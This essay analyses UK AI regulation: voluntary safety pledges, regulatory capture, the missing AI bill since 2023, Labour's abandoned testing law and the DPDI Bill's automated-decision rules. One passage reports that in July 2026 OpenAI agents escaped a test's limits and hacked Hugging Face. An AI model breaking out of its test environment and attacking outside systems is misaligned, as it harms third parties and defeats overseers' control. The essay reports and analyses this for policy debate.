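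The Lords committee also asked for mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, in the same report that rejected a broad law on language models. The government would see the results and have clear powers to suspend a release or order a recall if there was a credible threat to public safety.

A related objection is that officials know less than the developers they would regulate. The government's chief scientific adviser told the Lords committee that no AI test yet matched even the first stage of a medicine trial, and another witness warned that it would be hard to agree on a pass mark. Officials have learned a good deal since then. Kanishka Narayan, then a technology minister, told MPs in December 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025).

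Officials' remaining ignorance is partly due to the lack of a law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, recommended in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that developers of general-purpose models be required to report to the government, and that ministers consider giving regulators stronger powers to demand information. Officials can ask to see a model's test results without knowing how to build a safe model. But the objection still has force when it comes to blocking a release, because officials would first need to understand what the results mean.

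### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they regulate instead of the public. A large developer might welcome expensive licences and tests because it can afford them and a new competitor cannot. The Lords committee warned in 2024 that this risk was "real and growing". It said capture might happen through lobbying, through officials who lack technical knowledge and rely on a few companies for it, and through groupthink.

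Several witnesses shared the worry about regulatory capture. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, saw a very serious danger of it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against a "government-protected cartel" justified by speculative claims about risk. Investors in new AI companies benefit from light rules, and the committee noted that witnesses' interests partly shaped their arguments. But the suspicion was reasonable, because large technology companies had led many of the calls for further action on testing, and in 2023 OpenAI had supported licences for advanced systems.

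The committee asked for safeguards inside government, such as measuring how new rules affect competition, having outsiders challenge policy before ministers adopt it, and publishing proposed technical standards for consultation. Computer Weekly reported that after the government responded, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to the technology secretary to complain that the government had done too little to protect competition and guard against regulatory capture.

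Voluntary systems are open to capture too, because the companies largely write the rules themselves. American experience since 2024 also suggests that companies have more often used their influence to weaken laws than to turn them into barriers to competitors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills failed while those close to existing industry practice passed. New York legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bill after fierce opposition, and later bills largely dropped a proposal for mandatory shutdown switches.

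Most of these bills also apply only above a high threshold of computing power, cost or revenue, so they would usually exempt start-ups. A British law could do the same. This would help more with the cartel problem than with dilution, because the companies above the threshold would still have the most expertise and the most lobbyists.

### Whether existing law is enough

Ministers have long argued that Britain already regulates AI through other laws. Narayan told MPs in the December 2025 debate that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, when somebody applies it to a particular task, because the risk is easier to see and act on there. He cited data protection and equality law, which apply when software screens job applicants; competition law, which covers software that fixes prices; and the Online Safety Act, which covers some harm from chatbots.

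Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, replied that she knew of no British cases on the kind of algorithmic bias she was describing. Narayan said that nobody had pointed out a gap in equality law to him. The lack of cases could mean that such bias is rare, or that applicants never learn why a computer rejected them.

The second explanation fits the evidence in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which lists poor transparency, uncertain liability and the difficulty of tracing what caused a harm among the problems with existing protections. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee of MPs and peers called for an AI bill, a single regulator, and proportionate rules that target the greatest risks.

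Rules that apply where a model is used can leave responsibility with the wrong company. A director at BT told the Lords committee that her company worried about being held responsible for faults in a model without knowing its training data or how the developer had tested it. Clearer liability rules could give developers a reason to be careful without a new regulator, but a claim can succeed only after somebody has suffered harm and can prove the cause, which is too late if a model has helped someone make a weapon.

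The government has softened its position. Two days after the human rights report appeared, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that ministers should not assume existing rules would always be enough. Existing law works well for many everyday uses of AI but poorly for the summit commitments, which concern the model itself.

### Self-regulation in other industries

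Other industries' records suggest that self-regulation can work when members face consequences for failing an inspection. The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people. At first the programme had no outside inspections or meaningful penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, two management researchers, found in 2000 that its members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

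America's nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and its inspectors visit and grade every plant. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply over the next two decades. The institute deserves only part of the credit, because it was backed by a federal regulator that could close plants and that tightened its own rules after the accident. Most operators were also regional monopolies at the time, so spending more on safety did not lose them customers.

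*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI developers, like nuclear companies, have a reason to cooperate because one careless company could devastate the whole industry. It still expects developers to take too little care, because a company that cuts corners keeps the savings while its competitors share the damage. Distrust and competition law also make it hard for rivals to organise themselves. The paper proposes requiring developers to buy insurance, which would make the insurer a central body for policing safety. Companies might even earn more if the scheme prevented a disaster that turned the public against AI.

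The Lords committee also heard about medicine, aviation and finance. Medicines go through staged trials before release, and aviation shows that engineers can make high-stakes software safe and coordinate its rules internationally. These examples show that complicated technology can be regulated, but they provide little evidence about whether promises alone would have worked, because medicine and aviation have had binding law for decades.

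### Between a promise and a full statute

One compromise is to treat voluntary rules as a trial for later law, as happened with the companies' safety frameworks. A trial can reveal problems while they are still easy to fix, such as the ambiguous thresholds that Anthropic had trouble with. But legislators who copy industry practice tend to leave out what the industry dislikes, and a trial with no end date gives companies little reason to prepare for anything stricter.

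The industry is still proposing new voluntary schemes. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed a new voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as a path towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That would improve on each company checking itself. However, the financial body gets much of its power from the law, which requires most brokers to join and lets the body fine or expel them. A purely voluntary AI body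 would have no power over developers that chose not to join.

Another option is a law that makes each company follow its own published framework, as California's now does. Officials would not have to design technical rules, and a company could no longer quietly ignore what it had written. But a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less. Some developers already keep their legal and voluntary documents apart. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those obligations. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Keeping the documents separate makes administrative sense, but it also limits what a regulator can enforce.

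Fines would also strengthen the incentive Williams and Freund identified for a company not to declare that its model has reached a threshold, since declaring it would trigger a burdensome duty. A law of this kind therefore needs to set minimum requirements for the framework's contents and have someone outside the company check whether a model has reached a threshold.

Parliament could instead give ministers a reserve power to use only if promises failed. The threat alone might make developers keep their promises. In the invented example, the developer expects to lose £10m by skipping the test under the pledge and £240m under the statute. If it thought there was slightly more than a 13% chance that ministers would bring the statutory regime into force in time to catch it, its expected loss would exceed £40m and it would run the test. If it thought ministers would never use the power, the power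 would make no difference.

Reserve powers have drawbacks even when nobody uses them. Companies cannot be sure what rules they will face, and Parliament hands ministers wide discretion before it knows how they will use it. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, raised a similar concern about the very broad discretion in a clause the government proposed in October 2026. Ministers would also need to know that a promise had failed before they could respond, so a reserve power would work best if companies already had a legal duty to report test results and serious incidents.

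## What would an AI bill in the 2023 King's Speech have done, and why has none followed?

The proposal for an AI bill in the 2023 King's Speech came from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by the Conservative Greg Clark. The committee had been examining AI since October 2022 and had received more than 100 written submissions. On 31 August 2023, about ten weeks before the speech, it published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, which asked for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the coming session.

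The committee broadly accepted the government's policy. It thought relying on existing regulators was a sensible start, partly because new ones take a long time to set up, and it doubted that anyone could enforce the pause in AI development that some observers wanted. It listed twelve challenges that any rules would have to meet, ranging from bias and privacy to a possible threat to human life. The bill would have been modest. Ministers had said in the white paper that they expected to require regulators to have due regard to its five principles, and the committee reasoned that this alone justified a bill, to which ministers could add other measures if necessary. The committee also asked the government to check whether each regulator had the staff and legal powers to apply the principles.

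The committee's case for acting at once was mainly about timing. The session due to open in November would be the last before a general election, and the committee thought a new government was unlikely to pass a law before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By then the EU would have its AI Act. Companies that sell in many countries often find it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules everywhere, so EU law could become the working standard in Britain too, and the committee warned that it would "be hard to displace".

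Some of the committee's witnesses thought the EU's rules would be a poor standard. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK called the EU's approach "a model of how not to do it", and Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK objected to its fixed list of high-risk uses. Industry witnesses generally preferred the British principles. The committee saw this preference as a reason to hurry, because other countries were unlikely to follow a British alternative that existed only as a policy paper.

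### What a due regard duty would change

"Due regard" already has a fairly settled meaning in British law, mostly from cases on the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. A body with such a duty must consider the listed matters seriously and with an open mind before it decides. It does not have to reach a particular result, and courts usually let it decide how much weight each matter deserves.

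Such a duty can still have real effects. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by using live facial recognition without doing enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The ruling led the force to have the software tested, which gave the public evidence it would otherwise have lacked, and the force then resumed using it.

A duty tied to the white paper's principles would have worked in much the same way, but would have applied to regulators. In a hypothetical case, the Financial Conduct Authority is deciding whether lenders must explain to customers why an AI system refused them a loan. Its staff advise against a new rule because explanations would be expensive. Without the duty, the authority could base its decision only on the objectives Parliament has already given it, such as protecting consumers and promoting competition.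 The duty would also require it to consider whether customers could understand and challenge the refusal, because transparency and contestability are two of the white paper's five principles.

If the authority ignored contestability, a consumer group could ask the High Court to review its decision. The court could cancel the decision and order the authority to reconsider. The authority could then lawfully refuse the rule again, as long as it had properly considered contestability. Until it made a rule, the lender would have no new obligation. The duty also would not have given the authority new powers, so a regulator without the power to inspect an AI system would still have been unable to do so.

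The duty would have done even less about frontier AI. No British regulator has to approve an American company's release of a new model, so there is no decision for the duty to influence. The committee's proposed bill would therefore have left the summit commitments voluntary. The committee did not ask for compulsory testing of frontier models or for a power to stop a release.

The bill might have been more useful as a starting point for amendments. MPs and peers could have proposed amendments on frontier developers while the summit was still recent, and these would more likely have been within the scope of a general bill on AI regulation than of a bill about personal data. But ministers controlled the drafting and had a Commons majority to vote down any amendment they disliked.

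### The King's Speech of November 2023

The King's Speech on 7 November did not include an AI bill. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Science and Technology in the King's Speech 2023* (2023) lists two of the department's bills carried over from the previous session, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill and a bill on competition in digital markets. It also mentions a new legal framework to encourage innovation in technologies such as machine learning, but does not describe any AI safety duties.

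Clark called the omission disappointing. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), he repeated that this was the last chance to pass significant legislation before the election, and probably before 2025. He said the EU and the United States had since August both moved closer to setting the standard, and that by 2025 it might be too late for Britain's approach to become the international one.

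Ministers explained both before and after the King's Speech why they were in no hurry to legislate. In July 2023, Sunak told a committee of senior MPs that the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation", at least at first, by getting access to the models and evaluating them. In a speech a week before the summit, he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, as a point of principle, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Nine days after the King's Speech, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, told a Financial Times conference that there would be no AI law in the short term, because heavy-handed regulation could hold back the industry.

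Lack of parliamentary time is a weaker explanation. Ministers introduced a long, technical bill on self-driving vehicles the day after the King's Speech, and it became law on 20 May 2024, just before Parliament closed for the election. A short bill that only required regulators to consider five principles could probably have passed in the same six months if ministers had wanted it.

### When the government said binding rules might come

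The government answered more fully in February 2024, in its response to the white paper consultation. It still preferred to apply the principles without legal force, and said it would keep the due regard duty under review while it looked at regulators' own plans. On frontier AI it went further than the white paper, discussing binding requirements for the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. It also accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on the challenges AI poses, once the risks were better understood.

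It would consider such requirements only under certain conditions, roughly as follows:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and ministers had found a targeted way to reduce the risk
- ministers were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk
- new rules would not unduly hold back innovation or competition

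These conditions are useful because they give a way to judge whether the voluntary approach has failed. Eight Seoul signatories still had no safety framework in December 2025, so it is hard to be confident about all the relevant companies. Existing powers were not a substitute, because no British regulator could require a frontier developer to test a model before release. The first and last conditions are still open to argument because they depend on how Parliament would write the law and how large the risk is. The government never had to apply its own test because it lost the election five months later.

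By May 2024, Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had softened the request it made nine months earlier. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced its final report, the committee said that leaving AI to each sector's regulator was the right approach. It wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers and companies' promises proved insufficient.

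### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in the House of Lords on 22 November 2023, about two weeks after the King's Speech. It was much broader than the bill Clark's committee had proposed.

The first clause would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps in their responsibilities and accredit independent auditors. The Authority would have had to take account of the white paper's five principles and others, such as that businesses should test their AI thoroughly and be open about it. Another clause would have set up sandboxes, which let companies try new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision.

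Other clauses would have required ministers to make regulations that placed duties directly on companies:

- A business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to appoint an AI officer responsible for its safe, ethical and unbiased use.
- Anyone training an AI system would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had consent.
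- Suppliers of AI products would have to give customers clear warnings and labels, and a chance to refuse.
- Companies would have to let accredited auditors examine their systems.

The auditing clause was the most important for the summit commitments because it could have given outsiders legal access to a developer's work, which the Seoul signatories had not promised. But the bill did not set a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and it did not say that an auditor had to see a model before release or that the Authority could block the release. It was also so broad that a small shop using a chatbot could have had to appoint an AI officer, unless ministers wrote exemptions into the regulations. The required record of training data had more to do with copyright than with catastrophic risk.

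The Lords debated the bill in March 2024. Camrose, speaking for the government, said it was too soon to legislate, but the Lords passed the bill on 10 May. Parliament closed two weeks later, before the Commons had debated it. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and it lapsed again when the session ended in 2026. On 4 June 2026 he told the Lords that Britain needed a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

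### Labour's promise and the plan for compulsory testing

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election made a narrower promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won a large majority in July 2024, and the King's Speech that month said the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation for those developers. The speech gave no date for this legislation, and its list of bills still did not include one on AI.

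In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and to give AISI more independence from ministers. The Guardian later reported that Labour had originally wanted a short bill requiring companies to hand over their most powerful models for AISI to test. Of the bills that British governments have considered since 2023, this one came closest to giving the summit promises legal force. If it had passed, AISI would have had a legal right to test the models that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in September 2026, although the companies would then have faced conflicting demands from London and Washington.

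Ministers delayed the bill repeatedly. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had put it off because they wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By that summer, they were talking about a larger bill that would also cover copyright, after a long fight with peers and the creative industries over the use of creative work to train AI. The consultancy SEC Newgate wrote in a blog post that this "comprehensive" bill might not appear until mid-2026. Adding copyright made the bill harder to pass because it affected publishers, musicians and AI start-ups across the country, while a short testing law would have affected a few large developers.

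The plan lapsed in 2026. In February, according to Hansard, the government told the Lords it would "legislate where necessary", carefully and without stifling innovation. When peers asked about AI legislation again in July, a minister pointed to AISI and a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill", which was meant to make regulation support economic growth (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister's opening answer did not mention binding rules for frontier developers.

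Parliament did pass one relevant measure, the Crime and Policing Act 2026. An October 2026 House of Commons Library briefing notes that the Act lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used the power by then. The regulations would be binding, but the power's focus on illegal content makes it a poor substitute for the testing law that Labour had promised.

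### The calls for a bill in autumn 2026

Pressure on ministers grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Chi Onwurah, who now chaired Clark's old committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering "additional statutory requirements", and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. In practice, the government responded to that summer's incidents by announcing a team to deal with emergencies involving AI agents, which did not need a new law.

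Four days after Onwurah's letter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical form of AI that would far exceed human abilities. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating such systems in Britain, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement.

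ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel had argued in PoliticsHome that superintelligence was a threat to national security and that delaying international talks would make it harder to control. He described the events of that summer as "an early warning shot".

The bill was unlikely to become law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short speech but hardly any time for debate afterwards, and the government said it was not the right approach. Its second reading was due on Friday 13 November. The bill also deals with a different problem from the Seoul commitments, which cover dangerous abilities in models that companies are already building. A ban on superintelligence needs a way to identify a forbidden system before anyone finishes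 building it. Without one, the ban might take effect too late or block research its supporters did not want to stop.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Narayan told an event at Labour's conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He gave the unusual reason that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. The country did not have enough energy or data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

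This argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, not a criminal ban, and can avoid the claim by buying licences. Copyright law also does little to restrict models trained outside the UK. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. An American company could still sell superintelligence in Britain even if a lack of data centres prevented anyone from building it there.

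Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for an AI bill on 14 September, six days after he introduced his own. The committee's bill would be much broader than his. It would sort AI systems by risk, ban uses that are incompatible with human rights and require advance approval for other high-risk systems. The committee suggested that the bans could include some profiling and techniques that influence people without their awareness, with a public consultation on the details. Every company involved, from the developer to the business that uses the system, would have to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm, and those with more control would have heavier duties. A new regulator would enforce the rules.

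These proposals particularly target developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large technology companies could too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems and are often less able to spot a problem. Most of its evidence concerned harms people already suffer, including sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and unfair discipline at work. A bill to address these harms would resemble the EU AI Act more than Labour's plan for compulsory testing.

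The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on frontier AI in November. It listed ten gaps and recommended targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The committee thought none of these would be enough alone and asked ministers to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. Courts and regulators would have to work out what a general duty to prevent harm required of a developer.

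Ministers have neither accepted nor completely ruled out a law. In a letter to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, before the November report, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference, Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency and develop a global code. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more sceptical. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported his view that Britain could not slow the most advanced AI with domestic legislation. His argument was partly about keeping access to the best models.

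### Principle, timing and politics

Ministers have still not introduced an AI bill, but their reasons have changed. In 2023 they mainly argued that nobody understood the technology well enough to write good rules, that early rules would discourage investment, and that existing regulators knew their own sectors best. In 2026 Reynolds argued instead that a medium-sized country cannot control companies based elsewhere. These are serious arguments, and none of them depends on a shortage of parliamentary time.

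The arguments against legislating do not all apply to the same law. The worry about poorly understood technology is a weak objection to a due regard duty, which would have left every technical decision to regulators. It is also a weak objection to a testing law, which would have helped officials understand the models. Existing regulators' knowledge of their sectors is a good reason not to replace them, but none is responsible for frontier models. The argument about foreign developers applies most strongly to frontier AI and hardly at all to the British employers and lenders that the human rights committee wants to cover.

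No bill has followed partly because of timing and politics, including the approaching 2024 election, the change of government, the wish to stay close to the Trump administration, the copyright dispute and the arrival of a new Prime Minister in July 2026. These could explain why a government that wanted a law failed to pass one, but they don't show that a law would be bad.

Principle probably mattered more under the Conservatives. They had time for a short bill but chose not to introduce one, and they said openly that they thought it was too early. Labour's failure to introduce a bill is harder to explain this way. It promised binding rules, won the majority it needed to pass them and announced what they would contain. Its worry about driving companies away is partly a matter of principle, but it could have made the same argument when it wrote the manifesto. By early 2025, however, the government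 in Washington had changed and the dispute over copyright had grown.

### Did the delay cost Britain influence?

Clark's committee correctly predicted that there would be no new law before late 2025 if ministers missed the 2023 session, and the delay has been even longer. It was also right that the EU would legislate first. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and companies that sell there have had to adapt to them whatever Britain does.

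Clark's warning was less accurate about the United States. It came just after President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York then passed their own laws, so developers now deal with rules from the EU and several American states, and no single standard has become dominant. Sobel said in September 2026 that no country had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose. If he is right, Britain could still produce a law that others would want to copy.

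Even without a statute, Britain also kept a good deal of influence over how people test AI models. Other countries, including the United States and Japan, set up AI safety institutes after Britain did, and in 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still described Britain as a global leader in AI security research. But Clark was talking about influence over the rules that companies must follow, and Britain has had little to offer there. When European and American legislators wanted examples, they used the companies' safety frameworks.

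The bill Clark wanted probably would not have changed this, because other governments were unlikely to choose a due regard duty over the EU's detailed rules for frontier models. Labour's testing law would have had a better chance. If it had passed in 2025, Britain could have offered other countries a working example of a state institute with a legal right to test models before release. Britain may therefore have lost more influence through the delay after the 2024 election, which the committee could not have foreseen, than through the lack of a bill in 2023.

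The lack of a law also affects Britain's position in treaty negotiations. In September 2024 Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, pointed out in February 2026 that the convention would give Britain binding duties on risk management, transparency, accountability and remedies. He was unimpressed by ministers' "fine words" about it. Burnham will face a similar difficulty at the G20 if he asks other governments to accept obligations on frontier AI that Britain has not put into its own law.

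## Could the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill have regulated AI?

Ministers introduced no AI bill in 2023, but the DPDI Bill was already before Parliament. It would have rewritten parts of the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), one of the main laws that applied to AI. The bill could have regulated how banks, employers and public bodies use AI to make decisions about individuals, but ministers had drafted it mainly to relax the existing rules on such decisions. It was poorly suited to addressing the risks from frontier models that governments discussed at Bletchley.

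Data protection law applies to AI both when models are trained and when they are used. Developers train models on huge collections of text and images, which include names, faces and details of people's lives, and they need a lawful basis to use this personal data even if it is publicly available online. Organisations that use the models to process new personal data, such as job applications or medical records, must also comply with the law.

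Regulators have used data protection law against well-known AI products. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. That October, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over its assessment of a new chatbot's privacy risks. Snap produced a fuller assessment and the ICO closed the case. Both cases were about privacy, and neither regulator examined whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

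### What the bill would have changed

Ministers introduced a first version of the bill in July 2022 and put it on hold that September, when Liz Truss became Conservative leader. In March 2023 they replaced it with a second version that was mostly the same, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (Woodhouse and Conway, 2023). Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said the new version would reduce paperwork, add £4.7 billion to the economy over ten years and increase confidence in AI.

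The most important change for AI was to Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it had a legal effect on them or a similarly significant one, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation could automate such a decision only if this was necessary for a contract, the law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented.

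Clause 14 of the bill would have reversed this starting point by allowing organisations to leave significant decisions to software as long as they provided certain safeguards. The old restriction, with narrow exceptions, would have applied only to decisions using special category data, which includes information about health, race and religion. The bill would also have let ministers specify, through secondary legislation, which decisions were significant and how much human involvement took a decision outside the rules.

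The bill also changed the rules on impact assessments. Under the UK GDPR, an organisation must assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way likely to be dangerous for people, and must consult the ICO if it cannot reduce a high risk. The bill would have replaced these assessments with "assessments of high-risk processing". *UK data reform resurrected* (2024), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes the two as broadly similar. Consulting the ICO would have become optional. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, defended this change in a letter to peers (Camrose, 2024). He wrote that the ICO had found the compulsory rule did not lead organisations to share their assessments, and that the bill would let the ICO count voluntary consultation in an organisation's favour.

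The bill would have replaced the single Information Commissioner with an Information Commission run by a board. The commission would have had to consider innovation and competition, and ministers could have set its strategic priorities. Critics feared that this would weaken its independence and put at risk the EU's "adequacy" decision, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU to the UK. But the bill would have given the regulator stronger powers to investigate. It could have demanded particular documents, made an organisation pay for a report on its own conduct, and required staff to attend interviews. These powers would be useful in AI cases, where the organisation usually holds nearly all the evidence about how its system works.

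### One refused loan under the old law and the bill

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies online for a £5,000 loan. The lender's software examines her income, postcode and spending and rejects her within seconds, without any employee seeing the application.

Under the old Article 22, the lender needed one of the three exceptions before it could leave the decision to software. It would probably have argued that an instant automated check was necessary for the contract. The applicant could have replied that an employee could have made the decision just as well. If the ICO or a court had agreed with her, the lender would have had to change its system or start asking for explicit consent. Even if the lender was right, she could have given her side, contested the refusal and asked for a human to review it.

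Under the bill, the lender could have relied on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, such as its legitimate business interests, without needing any of the three exceptions. She would still have had a right to information about the decision and to a human review.

| Question | Old Article 22 | DPDI Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Can software alone refuse her? | Only if necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or with her explicit consent | Yes, on almost any lawful ground, if it uses no special category data |
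| Can she have a human review the refusal? | Yes | Yes |
| Can she put her case and contest the refusal? | Yes | Yes |
| When can the lender reject her request to see her data? | If the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive" | If the request is "vexatious or excessive" |
| Who decides which effects are significant? | The ICO and the courts, by interpreting the law | Ministers could, if both Houses approved |

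She would therefore have kept her right to challenge the refusal but lost most of her ability to challenge the lender's choice to automate it. That loss may matter little to someone who only wants the loan, but it matters more if the software treats thousands of applicants badly and few of them complain.

If the software had used information about her health, the stricter rules would have applied under the bill too. If an employee had properly considered the application, neither version of Article 22 would have covered the decision. Camrose told peers that a "cursory or rubber-stamping exercise" would not count as human involvement, but it is less clear whether an employee who approves hundreds of computer recommendations a day would count.

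Special category data is also a narrow class. In a Lords debate on 25 March 2024, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones cited a Dutch system that used data as innocuous as household water use to accuse people of benefit fraud. A British authority could have automated a similar decision under clause 14 without triggering the stricter rules.

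### The campaign to keep existing protections

The first of the Ada Lovelace Institute's 18 recommendations on AI regulation, published in July 2023, was that ministers reconsider the clauses of the bill that would make AI less safe for the people it affects. The institute objected that most duties to document and account for the use of personal data would apply only to high-risk processing, that automated decisions would become easier, and that the ICO would have less freedom to issue guidance independently of government. Legal analysis it had commissioned found that people already had too little protection when AI informed a decision about them, and the bill would weaken that protection further.

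The institute also connected the bill to the coming summit, arguing that international agreements were unlikely to make AI safer without strong domestic law to support them. It added that Britain would lose credibility if it loosened its own rules while asking other countries to take AI safety seriously. The point about consistency is fair, although a government can reasonably worry about biological weapons and still think that lenders face too much paperwork.

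In a national survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 59% of people said that clear procedures for appealing an AI decision to a human would make them more comfortable with the technology. Clause 14 kept such an appeal for significant decisions, so the survey is better evidence for making the safeguards work than for keeping the old restriction.

The law reform group JUSTICE opposed clause 14 outright in its *Clause 14 DPDI briefing* (2024). Peers from several parties took up the argument on 27 March, in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024). Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, said that safeguards "do not constitute a right", particularly if ministers could change them. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, said she had thought the government's policy was not to regulate AI, but that the bill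 did so by loosening the rules on automated decisions. She wanted peers to remove the clause until the public had debated it properly.

Camrose denied that the bill loosened any safeguards. He argued that the old rules were so uncertain that organisations avoided useful technology, and that clearer ones would make automation both more common and safer. The uncertainty was real, and a company that is unsure whether it qualifies for an exception may pay somebody to click "approve", which slows the decision without protecting anyone. The industry body techUK later supported very similar changes in its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) because they distinguished between low-risk and high-risk decisions.

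Camrose was less convincing on how the bill would make AI safer. He said a focus on outcomes makes organisations take responsibility for results, whereas detailed rules encourage them to follow a process. When Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then speaking for Labour, asked where the bill set out these outcomes, Camrose replied that there was no single list. The expected savings from the AI changes also looked small. Clement-Jones said the government's impact assessment put the savings on AI and machine learning at about £7.3 million, out of £295 million in lower compliance costs. The £7.3 million would not include any productivity gains from wider use of AI.

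Another dispute concerned ministers' power to "vary" the safeguards. The government said ministers could not use this power to weaken protection, but the Lords committee that checks such powers was not convinced. Camrose said ministers did not intend to weaken protection and could not remove any safeguard written into the bill. But setting a very short deadline for requesting a human review would have varied that safeguard without removing it.

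### Amendments to give the AI principles legal force

Some campaigners also saw the bill as a chance to add protections. In May 2023 Labour MPs proposed giving "decision subjects", identifiable people who are subject to data-based and automated decisions (Parallel Parliament, 2023), rights like those of people whose data an organisation holds. In November MPs tried to extend the safeguards to partly automated decisions. The government replied that such decisions already involved meaningful human judgement, according to *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023) by Connected by Data, a data policy campaign group. On the same day, a Labour amendment to keep the existing definition of high-risk processing lost by 275 votes to 198.

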